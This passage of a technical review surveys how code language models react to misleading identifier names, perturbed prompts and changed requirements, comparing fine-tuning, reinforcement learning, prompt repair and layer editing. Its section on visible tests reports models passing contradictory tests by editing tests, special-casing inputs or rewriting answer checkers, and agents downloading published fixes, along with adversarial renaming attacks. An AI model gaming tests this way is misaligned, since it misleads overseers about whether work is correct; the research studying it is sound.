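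Shen and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and fine-tuned four smaller models. All are now old. These are the pass@1 scores for code completion:

| Model | Original names | Similar | Anonymous | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.9% | 61.4% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2% | 52.3% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 83.1% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
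| GPT-4o mini | 88.2% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

On average, anonymous names lowered scores by 1.7 points, and misleading names, which suggested a different program, lowered them by 19.1. The models could mostly do without informative names, at least when they could see part of the solution. Similar names also lowered scores more than placeholders did. Shen and colleagues suggest that the substitute names have their own associations, but they did not test this.

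Function names seem to matter most. When the researchers changed one identifier at a time, changing the function's name produced the worst summaries, even though it appeared only about once per snippet, while parameters and local variables appeared two or three times. The comparison does not separate the effect of a name's meaning from the effect of its position at the top of the function.

### Whether answers follow the wrong names

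A lower score could just mean that strange names confuse a model. Shen and colleagues tested whether the misleading names steered the answers by showing each model a function with two descriptions, one of the function itself and one of the donor program.

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose correctly 92.8% of the time with original names, 81.4% with anonymous names and 52.4% with misleading names, which is close to guessing. The other three models chose correctly at least 98.6% of the time with original or anonymous names, but only 73% to 79% with misleading names. They could evidently recognise the code without useful names, so the misleading names themselves must have caused most of their errors.

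Misleading names also shifted the summaries towards the wrong program. The summaries resembled the donor's description more than a random unrelated one, although they still resembled the correct description most.

The researchers also give a code completion example in which a function that should calculate a mean absolute deviation received names such as `even_odd_count` and `even_count`. Its first line still calculated an average, but GPT-3.5 Turbo continued with code that counted even and odd numbers. With anonymous names, the model completed the function correctly. This single case does not show how often such errors occur.

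Reasoning models can make the same kind of mistake. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) links misleading names to more high-confidence errors, which are a particular problem for anyone who uses a model's confidence to decide which answers to check.

### Warning the model about names

Shen and colleagues first tried to reduce the effect through prompts. One prompt included examples of renamed code with correct answers. In another, they told the model that the names might have been altered, asked it to replace them with placeholders before answering, and gave an example of how to do so. A third combined both approaches.

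The prompts hardly changed summaries of code with original names. Several improved summaries of code with misleading names, but none closed the gap for any model. The measure was ROUGE-L, which scores how much of a reference description's wording appears in the summary in the same order. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 18.8 with original names and 12.8 with misleading names. The best prompt raised the second score to nearly 14.1, recovering about a fifth of the loss. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's best score with misleading names stayed below its score with anonymous names, so the prompt recovered at most about a quarter of the loss.

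Asking the models to replace misleading names with placeholders should have worked better. A model that replaced every such name and then used only the cleaned code should have scored as well as it did with anonymous names. Either the models replaced the names badly, or the original names were still in the prompt and continued to influence them.

Later studies found similar problems when models cleaned up obfuscated code, which has been made hard to read without changing what it does. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, reports that wrong but plausible names remained in the code the model reconstructed. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to translate obfuscated programs into Python, either directly or after restoring them to a readable form. Two of their five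 obfuscation methods replaced names.

Restoration lowered the scores of six models. GPT-4.1 correctly translated 92.9% of the original programs, 90.0% of the obfuscated ones, and 86.8% of the restored ones. Among programs it could translate in their original form, restoration fixed 70% of the failures caused by obfuscation but broke 8% of the successes. The overall effect was negative because successes far outnumbered failures. These results combine all five methods and do not isolate the effect of names, but they suggest that a clean-up step by the same model can introduce more errors than it removes. Replacing a bad name automatically before generation avoids some of this risk.

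### Fine-tuning on anonymous names

Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned three small models, CodeBERT, CodeT5 and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, to summarise code. They used the original training data (the control), a version with all eligible names anonymised, or an equal mixture of the two. The table gives ROUGE-L scores averaged over the three models.

| Training data | Original names | Anonymous names | Misleading names | Gap, original to anonymous | Gap, anonymous to misleading |
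|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.5 | 14.7 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Anonymous | 20.0 | 17.6 | 14.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Mixed | 21.1 | 17.7 | 12.0 | 3.4 | 5.7 |

Training on anonymous names recovered about 44% of the score lost to anonymous names and 36% of the score lost to misleading ones. It also lowered the score on code with its original names by 1.4 points. This drop accounts for more than a quarter of the reduction in the gap between original and misleading names.

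Mixed training did as well on anonymous names and kept nearly all of the performance on normal code, but it recovered only 7% of the performance lost to misleading names. The gap between anonymous and misleading names widened for all three models because they improved much more on code with placeholder names than on code with misleading ones.

One possible explanation, which the experiment does not test, is that mixed data teaches a model to rely on names that look like ordinary words, and to rely more on the rest of the code when it sees placeholders like `var0`. Misleading names also look like ordinary words, so the model still relies on them. Training only on placeholders does not reward a model for relying on the names that Face/Off replaces.

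Shen and colleagues left misleading names out of the fine-tuning data because random donors do not give a stable training target. The results on misleading names are therefore a small test of whether the benefit of fine-tuning carries over to an unseen perturbation. It carried over only partly, mainly when the training data contained no ordinary local names.

### How much of the gap should disappear

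Some of the performance gap between code with original names and code with anonymous names would remain even for a model that understood the code perfectly. A name may indicate what a calculation is for, which may not be clear from the calculation alone. ROUGE-L can also penalise a correct summary that uses different words from the reference. Only 2 of the 600 descriptions in the main tests contained the exact function name, but descriptions can still contain individual words from a name.

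The gap between a model's scores with anonymous and misleading names is a better measure of excessive reliance because it doesn't penalise a model for using good names. The code contains enough evidence for the model to reach its score with anonymous names, so if it discounted misleading names, it should score about as well with them. The comparison is imperfect because anonymous names may alert a model that something is unusual.

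Shen and colleagues also asked three models to identify the types, such as list or integer, of 317 variables when the surrounding code was enough to determine the answer. Replacing the original names with anonymous or misleading ones changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Models can therefore give names little weight when the answer is easy to find in the code. Many of these variables had simple types, so the result may not extend to harder questions.

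The gaps persisted, so neither a warning nor training with placeholders was enough to make these models disregard false names. It might still be possible to train the problem away. The fine-tuned models were small and none trained on misleading names, while the larger models received only new prompts. The published scores also include no measure of variation between training runs, and Shen and colleagues didn't test whether the fine-tuning improved code generation.

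### When the names disappear

The gap also depends on what kind of code the model reads. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, removed informative names from two benchmarks and compared the summaries of four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. They did not train the models. They used GPT-4o to judge the meaning of each summary, which relies less on matching words than ROUGE-L does.

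Renaming lowered the average score for whole-class summaries by 19 points on ClassEval, which contains classes with descriptive names. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.3 to 58.7. In one case, it recognised a Minesweeper game from the original names but described only updates to a grid after the names were changed. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, scores fell by only about three points on average. Names there are typically two characters long, compared with about eight in ClassEval, so renaming removed less information.

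Le and colleagues then asked the models to predict a program's output, which does not depend on its names. They used 37 difficult examples from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, with four kinds of replacement. These are the average pass@1 scores for the four models:

| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Placeholders | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Strings of look-alike characters | 75.8% | 76.3% |
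| Terms from an unrelated field | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Names that imply the wrong behaviour | 81.1% | 87.2% |

On LiveCodeBench, names that implied the wrong behaviour hurt performance less than placeholders did, the reverse of the pattern in Face/Off. The prompt told the models to work through the program step by step, which may have made false names less likely to mislead them. Look-alike strings hurt performance most on both benchmarks. They don't imply the wrong behaviour, but they are hard to tell apart, so some of the loss probably came from mixing up variables rather than from lacking helpful names.

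Memorization may explain another part of the drop. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model predicted the output for the old input. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did this for 13 programs with their original names, 5 with look-alike strings as names and 2 with misleading names. Familiar names seem to have helped it recall answers from the benchmark. When renaming lowers a score for this reason, it removes an advantage the model should not have had, so training should not aim to restore the old score.

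The effect of renaming variables varies widely among newer models. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99.2% on the original programs in CruxEval, another test of output prediction. After variables were renamed, GPT-5.2 fell to about 76%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.4%. GPT-5.2 fell by about the same amount after other changes that preserved the programs' meaning, so its problem may not be specific to names.

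### Other training on renamed code

Training on renamed code predates the current generation of models. *DOBF* (2021) hid the names in programs and pretrained a model to recover them. The best version recovered 45.6% of the names when all were hidden. This training rewards a model for working out what code does, but it also strengthens the link between code and its usual names. A model that learned this link well could still trust a false name.

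Another approach is to train a model to rename code. In *Using Contrastive Learning to Improve Two-Way Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Nikiema, Samhi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to obfuscate Java programs and then asked them to reverse the process. With ordinary fine-tuning, the success rate on the reverse task was 0%. Adding pairs of programs to the training, some with the same meaning and some with different meanings, raised it to between 39% and 52%, depending on the model and the kind of obfuscation.

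After fine-tuning on three naming patterns, GPT-4.1 mini used one of the three in about 99% of its outputs. The training rewarded copying the patterns, so this result is weak evidence about understanding. But it shows how readily a model learns one style of replacement, as the CodeParrot models may have done with `func`.

For code generation, the closest evidence comes from another version of ProCURE, described in *Strengthening Programming Comprehension in Large Language Models through Code Generation* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Nearly half of its altered programs have random names or existing names swapped among variables. Averaged over three models, the consistency score was 31.8% before training, 40.1% after ordinary fine-tuning on the altered programs and 50.5% with ProCURE's own loss. The score combines renaming with three structural changes to the code, so it does not show how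 much the models improved on names.

*Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) tested the effect of names more directly. Random names lowered the summary score of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model by 15.2%, but by only 0.3% when the model also received a graph of the program's structure. The graph gives the model evidence that does not depend on informative names, while placeholder training removes the names without adding such evidence.

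*ConceptCoder* (2026) used a harsher test for models that detect security flaws. The researchers renamed variables in the test programs, using names that had appeared only in training examples with the opposite label, and inserted unused function calls chosen the same way. Adding lessons about programming concepts to ordinary fine-tuning improved the results of every model tested. Because the test changed names and calls together, the gain cannot be attributed to better handling of names alone.

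## Reinforcement learning, changed requirements and visible tests

Fine-tuning on prompts with placeholders, typos or missing words still trains a model to reproduce a particular program. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own programs and earns a reward for those that pass a set of tests. This might weaken the link between a familiar prompt and a familiar answer, but it also allows a new kind of failure in which a program passes the tests without solving the task.

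### Rewarding programs that work

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises the loss $L_{\text{SFT}}$ on the tokens of a reference solution. RL instead maximises the average reward R of the programs y that the model writes for a prompt x:

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the usual form of the reward R, which is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

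Suppose a task is to find the k largest numbers in a list, and the reference solution calls `heapq.nlargest`. SFT penalises a model for preferring to sort the list and take the last k items, which is also correct, whereas RL rewards both programs equally. If the task is changed to finding the k smallest numbers, a correct solution may differ from the old one only in calling `heapq.nsmallest`. SFT spreads its loss over all the tokens of the solution, so a model that gets only the function name wrong already has a low loss. In RL, a copy of the old solution fails the tests and gets no reward.

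This advantage depends on the training tasks. If every function called `sort` has to sort, a model that relies on the name gets full reward. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) notes that systematic changes in the prompt have received little attention in research on RL with checkable rewards.

The best-known comparison of the two methods, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), includes a card game. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. More RL training raised scores under the new rule, while more SFT lowered them, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The models still needed some SFT first, to make the format of their answers stable enough for RL.

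Later work disputes that SFT itself causes the failure to generalise. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traces the failure to training instructions that never varied, which led the model to keep counting face cards as 10 after the instructions changed. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalise as well as RL given enough suitable data. Varied training data may therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

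### Changing one requirement

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the CodeFort team) made a similar comparison for code in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*. They had GPT-5 change one element of the logic in a reference solution, keep the function's arguments, and write a new description as close as possible to the old one. Unlike a perturbation, this rewrite changes the correct answer.

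For example, one original task asks for a number in binary, so 8 becomes "1000", and the rewritten task asks for the bits in reverse order, so 8 becomes "0001". Another rewrite asks for the k smallest numbers instead of the k largest. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved both originals and failed both rewrites. But such a failure doesn't always show that a model relied on a familiar solution. A third rewrite replaces decagonal numbers with dodecagonal numbers, which follow a different formula, and a model could fail because it gets the new formula wrong.

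The researchers rewrote all 378 tasks of MBPP+ and all 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark whose tasks call many software libraries. Four programmers compared the rewrites with the originals and judged 79% of the BigCodeBench rewrites equally difficult, 11% harder and 10% easier.

The harmful memorisation index combines two measurements. The first is how closely the model's answer to the rewritten task resembles the original reference solution. For task i, this similarity averages the overlap between the two programs' syntax trees and the similarity of their text:

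$$S_i=\frac{\text{AST}_i+\text{Edit}_i}{2}$$

The second, the relative loss (RAD), is the relative drop in accuracy from the original tasks to the rewritten ones, or zero if accuracy rises.

The index is the average similarity multiplied by this loss:

$$\text{HMI}=\overline{S}\times\text{RAD}$$

It is high only if a model's answers stay close to the old solutions and the model's accuracy falls. Despite the name, a high value does not show that a task was in the training data.

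### Supervised fine-tuning compared with PPO

Zhang and colleagues trained models on four fifths of the original BigCodeBench tasks and tested them on the other 228, in both original and rewritten form. They trained each model separately with SFT and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is an RL method that makes the model's more successful programs more likely, while limiting how much each update can change the model. The reward was 1 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise.

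For Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SFT raised accuracy on the original tasks but also raised the index substantially. PPO kept the index near or below the level of the untrained models, with competitive accuracy. The index also rose as SFT went on:

| SFT checkpoint | Qwen2.5-7B accuracy | Index | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B accuracy | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 36.0% | 0.154 | 36.0% | 0.154 |
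| Lowest validation loss | 37.7% | 0.173 | 40.8% | 0.186 |
| Late | 39.5% | 0.180 | 42.5% | 0.222 |

From the second checkpoint to the last, the Coder model solved four more original tasks, while its index rose by about a fifth.

Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern, and its results show how the index works. After SFT, the average similarity was 0.4087 and the relative loss 0.4444, which gives an index of 0.4087 × 0.4444 = 0.182. The number of tasks solved follows from the reported rates:

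| Training | Original tasks solved | Rewritten tasks solved | Similarity | Relative loss | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 37 | 0.192 | 0.373 | 0.072 |
| SFT | 63 | 35 | 0.409 | 0.444 | 0.182 |
| PPO | 61 | 39 | 0.222 | 0.360 | 0.080 |

The index after SFT is more than twice the index after PPO, but the two models differ by only four in the number of rewritten tasks they solved. With about 16% of 228 tasks solved, the standard error of such a comparison is roughly five or six tasks, so this difference could easily be chance. SFT's relative loss is higher partly because the SFT model solved more of the original tasks.

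Most of the gap in the index between the SFT and PPO models comes from how similar their answers are to the old solutions. If the SFT model's answers had been only as similar as the PPO model's, its index would have been 0.099. SFT trains a model on BigCodeBench's reference solutions, so the model's programs may resemble those solutions in style even when they follow the new requirement. The average also includes correct answers, which can look much like the old solutions because only one element of each task has changed.

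The researchers define a second version of the index that counts similarity only where a model solved the original task but failed the rewritten one. This version excludes correct answers, but style can still affect the score. The comparison is therefore good evidence that SFT makes programs look more like the reference solutions, but weaker evidence that PPO helps a model notice a changed requirement. Zhang and colleagues also caution that the comparison does not establish a general advantage for PPO.

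### When ignoring a change is the mistake

As a control, the researchers had the same language model reword the original descriptions without changing the tasks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 38.0% of BigCodeBench tasks in their original form, 34.7% after rewording and 19.7% after a requirement changed. Across five Qwen2.5 models, the share of tasks solved fell by a relative average of 5% after rewording and 46% after a requirement changed. On MBPP+, the corresponding drops were 0% and 12%.

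The BigCodeBench figures may overstate the gap between reworded and rewritten tasks. The reworded tasks kept their original tests, but the rewritten tasks needed new ones, which may check details the new description leaves out. For MBPP+, the researchers reused the old test inputs and calculated the new outputs from the rewritten solution, so its smaller gap is easier to trust.

These results point to a risk in training for robustness. Augmented fine-tuning teaches a model to give the same answer when "largest" becomes "biggest". A model could learn this by interpreting the description more accurately, or by relying less on it and more on the function's name and the examples. Either would raise its score on synonyms. But if "largest" became "smallest" under the same function name, a model that relied on the name and examples would probably write code that returns the wrong numbers.

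This is an inference rather than a measured effect. Zhang and colleagues did not train models on perturbed prompts, and neither Liu and colleagues nor the CodeFort team tested their models on descriptions with a changed requirement. An experiment to detect the problem would need some test prompts for which the answer should stay the same and others for which it should change. Training on both kinds, through SFT or RL, would also penalise a model for ignoring the description.

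### Reinforcement learning on noisy prompts

RL can also address noisy wording directly. Yang and colleagues' method rewards programs for resembling a target based on the model's own corrected version of the prompt.

The researchers used three kinds of noise: keyboard typos, synonyms, and paraphrases by a large language model. The correction should fix obvious errors and keep the meaning. If it changes the prompt's length by more than half, the method discards it and uses the noisy prompt to find the target. For DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on HumanEval prompts with typos, the method discarded 74% of the corrections.

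To update the model, the method compares the rewards of its programs for the same noisy prompt. If program i earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. These are the pass@1 scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the largest model tested:

| Benchmark | Noise | Clean prompts | Noisy, before | Noisy, after |
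|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Typos | 91.5% | 79.9% | 81.7% |
| HumanEval | Synonyms | 91.5% | 81.7% | 82.9% |
| HumanEval | Paraphrase | 91.5% | 69.5% | 72.0% |
| LeetCode | Typos | 75.0% | 63.9% | 71.1% |
| LeetCode | Synonyms | 75.0% | 63.3% | 71.7% |
| LeetCode | Paraphrase | 75.0% | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| MBPP | Typos | 81.2% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| MBPP | Synonyms | 81.2% | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| MBPP | Paraphrase | 81.2% | 78.2% | 78.8% |

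Training recovered 11% to 16% of the drop in score on HumanEval, but about two thirds or more of the drop from typos and synonyms on LeetCode. On MBPP with typos, the trained model scored higher than the original model had on clean prompts, so training must have improved more than its tolerance of typos.

Another test supports this. The method raised DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's score by an average of 3.2 points on clean benchmarks and 4.0 points on noisy ones, so most of this model's improvement seems to come from practice on the benchmark's problems, and less than a point from better handling of noise.

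The method helped much less with kinds of noise that the model had not seen in training. After training on paraphrased HumanEval prompts, the same model gained 0.7 points on typos and 1.8 on synonyms, or about one and three problems. When it was trained on the same kind of noise it was tested on, it gained 2.5 and 4.8 points. This test used only one small model.

The reward is also an unreliable guide to correctness. The correlation between a program's reward and whether it passed HumanEval's tests was only about 0.4. Depending on the noise, 54% to 65% of the targets passed, compared with 44% to 56% of randomly chosen programs, so many updates still moved the model towards a wrong answer.

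Rewarding agreement does little to help a model notice a faulty request. Yang and colleagues wrote 57 prompts with missing, contradictory or ambiguous requirements, or several tasks at once. With GPT-5 as the judge, the trained model handled eight successfully, compared with six before training. Its score for dealing with the fault rose only from 1.49 to 1.61 out of 5.

### Fine-tuning against memorised detail

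A different approach keeps SFT but limits how much detail the model can carry forward from the prompt. In *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that pretrained models have often memorised much of their fine-tuning data, and that this stops them from learning anything more general. Removing the most memorised 10% of a dataset of Verilog, a chip-design language, raised pass@1 substantially.

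Their method avoids having to find and remove such examples. A small added network turns the model's middle-layer representation of the prompt, h(x), into a compressed version, z. Training then adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

$$L=L_{\text{SFT}}+\alpha\Big(D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z\mid h(x))\,\|\,p(z)\big)-\beta\log p(y\mid z)\Big)$$

The first new term penalises prompt-specific details in z by pulling the distribution of z towards a fixed distribution, p(z). The second rewards keeping the information in z that the model needs to predict the solution y. The constants α and β set the strength of the penalty and the balance between the two terms.

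On human-written Verilog problems, DeepSeek-Coder-7B scored 42.6% pass@1 after ordinary fine-tuning and 52.0% with the new loss. The share of problems it solved in all ten attempts rose from 27.6% to 48.1%, but the share it solved at least once fell from 57.8% to 55.8%. The method seems to have made the model more consistent without increasing the range of problems it could solve. On HumanEval, Llama-3-8B's pass@1 rose from 56.7% to 61.6%.

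Some of the scores for another model, CodeLlama-7B, must be wrong, because its pass@10 on the human-written problems is lower than its pass@5, and extra attempts can't reduce the chance of at least one success. More importantly, Wang and colleagues used only standard benchmarks with unaltered prompts, so the scores don't show whether a compressed representation discards only irrelevant wording or also small changes that matter.

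### Code that fits only the visible tests

A model has example bias, as measured by removing the worked examples, if it fails to solve a task without them. Examples can also cause the opposite problem, where a model writes code that works for the visible cases but fails on others. Given the single test `square(3) == 9`, a model could write a function that always returns 9. Detecting this requires tests the model has not seen. Dropping examples during fine-tuning addresses only the first problem.

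*Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) measured how much visible tests affect a model's score. Five models, including GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, were given the 148 hardest BigCodeBench tasks. Without tests in the prompt, the models solved between 15.5% and 24.4% of the tasks on the first attempt. With all the tests visible, they solved between 37.2% and 54.7%, whether or not the prompt prohibited using them. Some models did better with the prohibition than without it.

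The models clearly relied on the tests, but they did not necessarily write code only for those cases. The researchers used short descriptions, which can leave out details that a test can supply, such as the exact form of an output. Because the visible tests were also used for scoring, the increase combines a better understanding of the task with fitting to the tests.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by making the tests contradict the description. It takes tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and either changes an expected result or adds a second, conflicting one. For example, one altered test expects a count of 3 where the description implies 2. The prompt tells models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a model can pass only by breaking these instructions.

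GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered result and 54% of those with conflicting results. On LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one altered result. The models passed by editing the tests, redefining what "equal" means, returning different results on repeated calls, or writing special cases for the tested inputs. Only writing special cases is clearly the same as fitting code to worked examples. On SWE-bench tasks with one altered result, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

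The prompt's wording had a large effect. On LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with strict instructions to stop and explain any flawed test. OpenAI's o3 still passed 33% with the strict prompt. On SWE-bench, letting the model stop and ask for human help lowered GPT-5's pass rate from 54% to 9%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less. These models date from 2025, and the experiment changed their instructions and tools, not their training.

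Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered scores on the normal tasks. The drop in cheating was nearly inevitable, since a model has little chance of passing a false test it can't see, so it doesn't show that the model would behave differently if the tests were visible again. Making the tests read-only restored scores on the normal tasks and stopped the model from editing the tests, but not from writing code that special-cased them.

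Hiding tests also doesn't guarantee a general solution when a model gets repeated feedback. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), models revised 220 failed patches using tests that a language model had written. Of the 22 revised patches that passed those tests, 14 failed the benchmark's own hidden tests. When the researchers revealed only whether a patch had passed, fewer patches passed the generated tests, but the share of those that failed the hidden tests stayed high. Some generated tests may have been wrong, which would mislead even a model that was trying to solve the problem properly.

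### Training for general solutions

In RL, weak tests reinforce this behaviour, because an incorrect program that passes them earns the same reward as a correct one. The risk is greatest when the tests that determine the reward also appear in the prompt. In the training data for *Dr. Boot* (2025), a project on repairing code, 89 of 1,951 problems had examples in the prompt that exactly matched the hidden tests. Models trained with full access to the examples overfitted to them.

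One remedy is to score programs with more varied tests. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a training set with about 200 tests per problem, designed to expose hidden errors, and reports a large reduction in wrong programs that pass. However, extra tests don't protect against a model copying solutions it finds elsewhere. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that agents downloaded published fixes instead of working them out, so its developers also screened the training environments and added training examples that discourage this.

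Another remedy is to hide the tests that determine the reward. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a task that required support for default values in functions written either as `func (a = 1)` or as `func f(a = 1)`. Before training, the model handled and tested only the first form. After RL with a hidden grader, it began with the second form, the example in the specification, and then tried many variants. Since it couldn't see the grader, its best preparation was to test the stated requirement. This is a single case, but a remedy for example bias should produce this behaviour.

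Inoculation prompting is useful when the training data already contains bad solutions. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-7B on MBPP problems whose answers hard-coded the result of the one visible test. They added an instruction to each training prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", and left it out during testing. They counted an answer as correct only if it passed the visible test and two hidden tests.

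The instruction is meant to account for the hard-coding, so that the model learns to hard-code on request rather than by default. Models trained with the instruction wrote more correct solutions and hard-coded less than those trained without it. With two of the four instructions, the model did better than before training, even though every training answer was hard-coded. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

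Before training, none of the instructions made Qwen2-7B hard-code anything, so it is unclear how the model connected the instructions with hard-coding. Wichers and colleagues found signs that the protection weakens with longer training. When asked to hard-code, a later model, Qwen2.5-7B, did so more often after inoculation than after ordinary training.

Their experiments used only SFT, but *Countdown-Code* (2026) extends the method to RL. The training prompt for two Qwen models included a sentence stating that they could pass by rewriting the function that checked their answers. Once the researchers removed that sentence, the models almost never rewrote the function. A developer can write a sentence this specific only after discovering the loophole.

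## Repairing the prompt or editing selected weights

Fine-tuning on typos or placeholder names also requires a developer to know the fault in advance, and it takes thousands of examples and updates. Two other approaches avoid most of that training. One repairs the prompt before it reaches the code model and leaves the model unchanged. The other changes a small part of the model's weights, using as little as one example of the fault.

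### Generating a better function name

In *How Important are Good Method Names in Neural Code Generation*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) measured how much bad function names harm code generation, then tried to undo the harm. RADAR-Attack, their method for finding such names, searches for a new function name that is close to the original in spelling and meaning but makes the model write bad code.

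The attack lowered CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a program resembles a reference solution, by 20% to 39% for three small models fine-tuned to write code (CodeGPT, PLBART and CodeT5). It lowered pass@1 by 32% to 44% for three larger models without fine-tuning (Replit's code model, CodeGen and CodeT5+). All three larger models solved a problem called `greatest_common_divisor` but failed it when the researchers simply renamed the function `foo` and left the description unchanged.

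RADAR-Defense generates a new name from the description and gives it to the code model in place of the user's. On a Java dataset, CodeT5 scored 46.09 on CodeBLEU with the original names, 31.58 with attacked names and 46.11 with the generated names. Because the new name depends only on the description, the user's name doesn't affect it, and the method needs no examples of bad names. The researchers also adapted a method that does need such examples, because it retrains the model on attacked names.

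These models are now old, and a full recovery in CodeBLEU does not guarantee that the programs work. The defence leaves the code model as dependent on names as before and just supplies the kind of name it depends on. It works only if the description is sound and complete. If a user writes `sort_descending` above a description that says "sort the list", a name generated from the description will probably lose the direction. A coding tool would also have to restore the user's name afterwards, because other code may call the function by that name.

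### Repairing the description

A damaged description is harder to replace, since it is usually the fullest statement of the task. Rabbi and colleagues tried to correct damaged descriptions with Magicoder-7B, which they chose because the other five models in their study tended to answer a repair request with code. They extracted the description from each of their perturbed HumanEval prompts, which covered ten kinds of perturbation in Java, C++ and JavaScript. They told Magicoder to correct the grammar, spelling and typos without deleting information or adding code. They then put the corrected text back into the prompt and had the same model write the program.

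The table gives worst-case results over five versions of each prompt, averaged over the ten perturbations. The last column is the net gain divided by the drop from the clean score.

| Language | Clean prompts | Perturbed prompts | Newly solved after repair | Newly failed after repair | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 55% | 37% | 6.4% | 4.3% | 12% |
| Java | 63% | 42% | 7.4% | 5.8% | 8% |
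| JavaScript | 51% | 30% | 11.7% | 4.6% | 33% |

After repair, the model failed about one in nine of the C++ problems it had previously solved on perturbed prompts, and about one in seven in Java and JavaScript, although Rabbi and colleagues describe new failures as rare. In C++, it solved 33.1% of problems both before and after repair, and another 4.3% only before. Together these make up the 37% it had solved before repair, so the percentages must be shares of all problems, even though in one place the paper describes the percentage of newly solved problems as a share of failed cases.

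Repair worked best on misplaced spaces and damaged characters, as in "Filter aninpu t list of str ings". It did little for descriptions with synonyms swapped in or descriptions translated into another language and back, and sometimes made them worse. The researchers explain that such text is already fluent, so a model told to fix errors has nothing to correct, and its rewrite may drift further from the original meaning. This explanation fits back-translation better than synonyms, because their own example of a synonym changes "a given prefix" to "a give prefix", which is visibly wrong. They suggest, but did not test, using the function's signature as a guide. If an argument has the type string, a repair model could infer that "chain" should be "string".

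A more open-ended repair can do much more harm. Liu, Yang and colleagues tested self-denoising, in which the model rewrites its own prompt several times to remove noise. It lowered pass@1 in six of eight settings. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell from 30.0% to 1.4% on HumanEval prompts with typos and missing letters, but rose from 19.0% to 44.4% on MBPP prompts with the same noise. The researchers suggest that the meaning is more likely to drift in HumanEval's longer prompts. A fall to 1.4% seems too large for drift alone, so the rewriting may also have damaged the signature or the layout, which would make almost any program fail. The length check in noisy test-time reinforcement learning partly guards against this.

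### Editing one layer with CREME

Liu, Yang and colleagues' own method, CREME, edits the model instead of the prompt. In one of their examples, CodeLlama-7B was asked for a function that returns 2ⁿ modulo p and correctly wrote `pow(2, n, p)`. When the description contained the typos "mmodulo" and "numerixs", it wrote `(n * 2) % p`, although the five worked examples in the prompt were unchanged.

CREME starts from one such pair of prompts, along with the problem's tests. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 32 of them in CodeLlama-7B, and each layer produces a vector called a hidden state for every token. The first step is to find a layer where correcting the hidden states restores the right answer:

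1. The model writes programs for both prompts, and the tests give a pass rate for each.
2. At one layer, CREME replaces the hidden states of the perturbed prompt with those of the clean prompt. The remaining layers run as usual, and the tests give a new pass rate.
3. CREME repeats this for every layer and picks the one that restores the most.

The score for layer ℓ is the share of the lost pass rate that comes back:

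$$\text{restoration}_\ell=\frac{P_\ell^{\text{patched}}-P_{\text{perturbed}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{perturbed}}}$$

If several layers tie, CREME takes the one where the two prompts' hidden states differ most.

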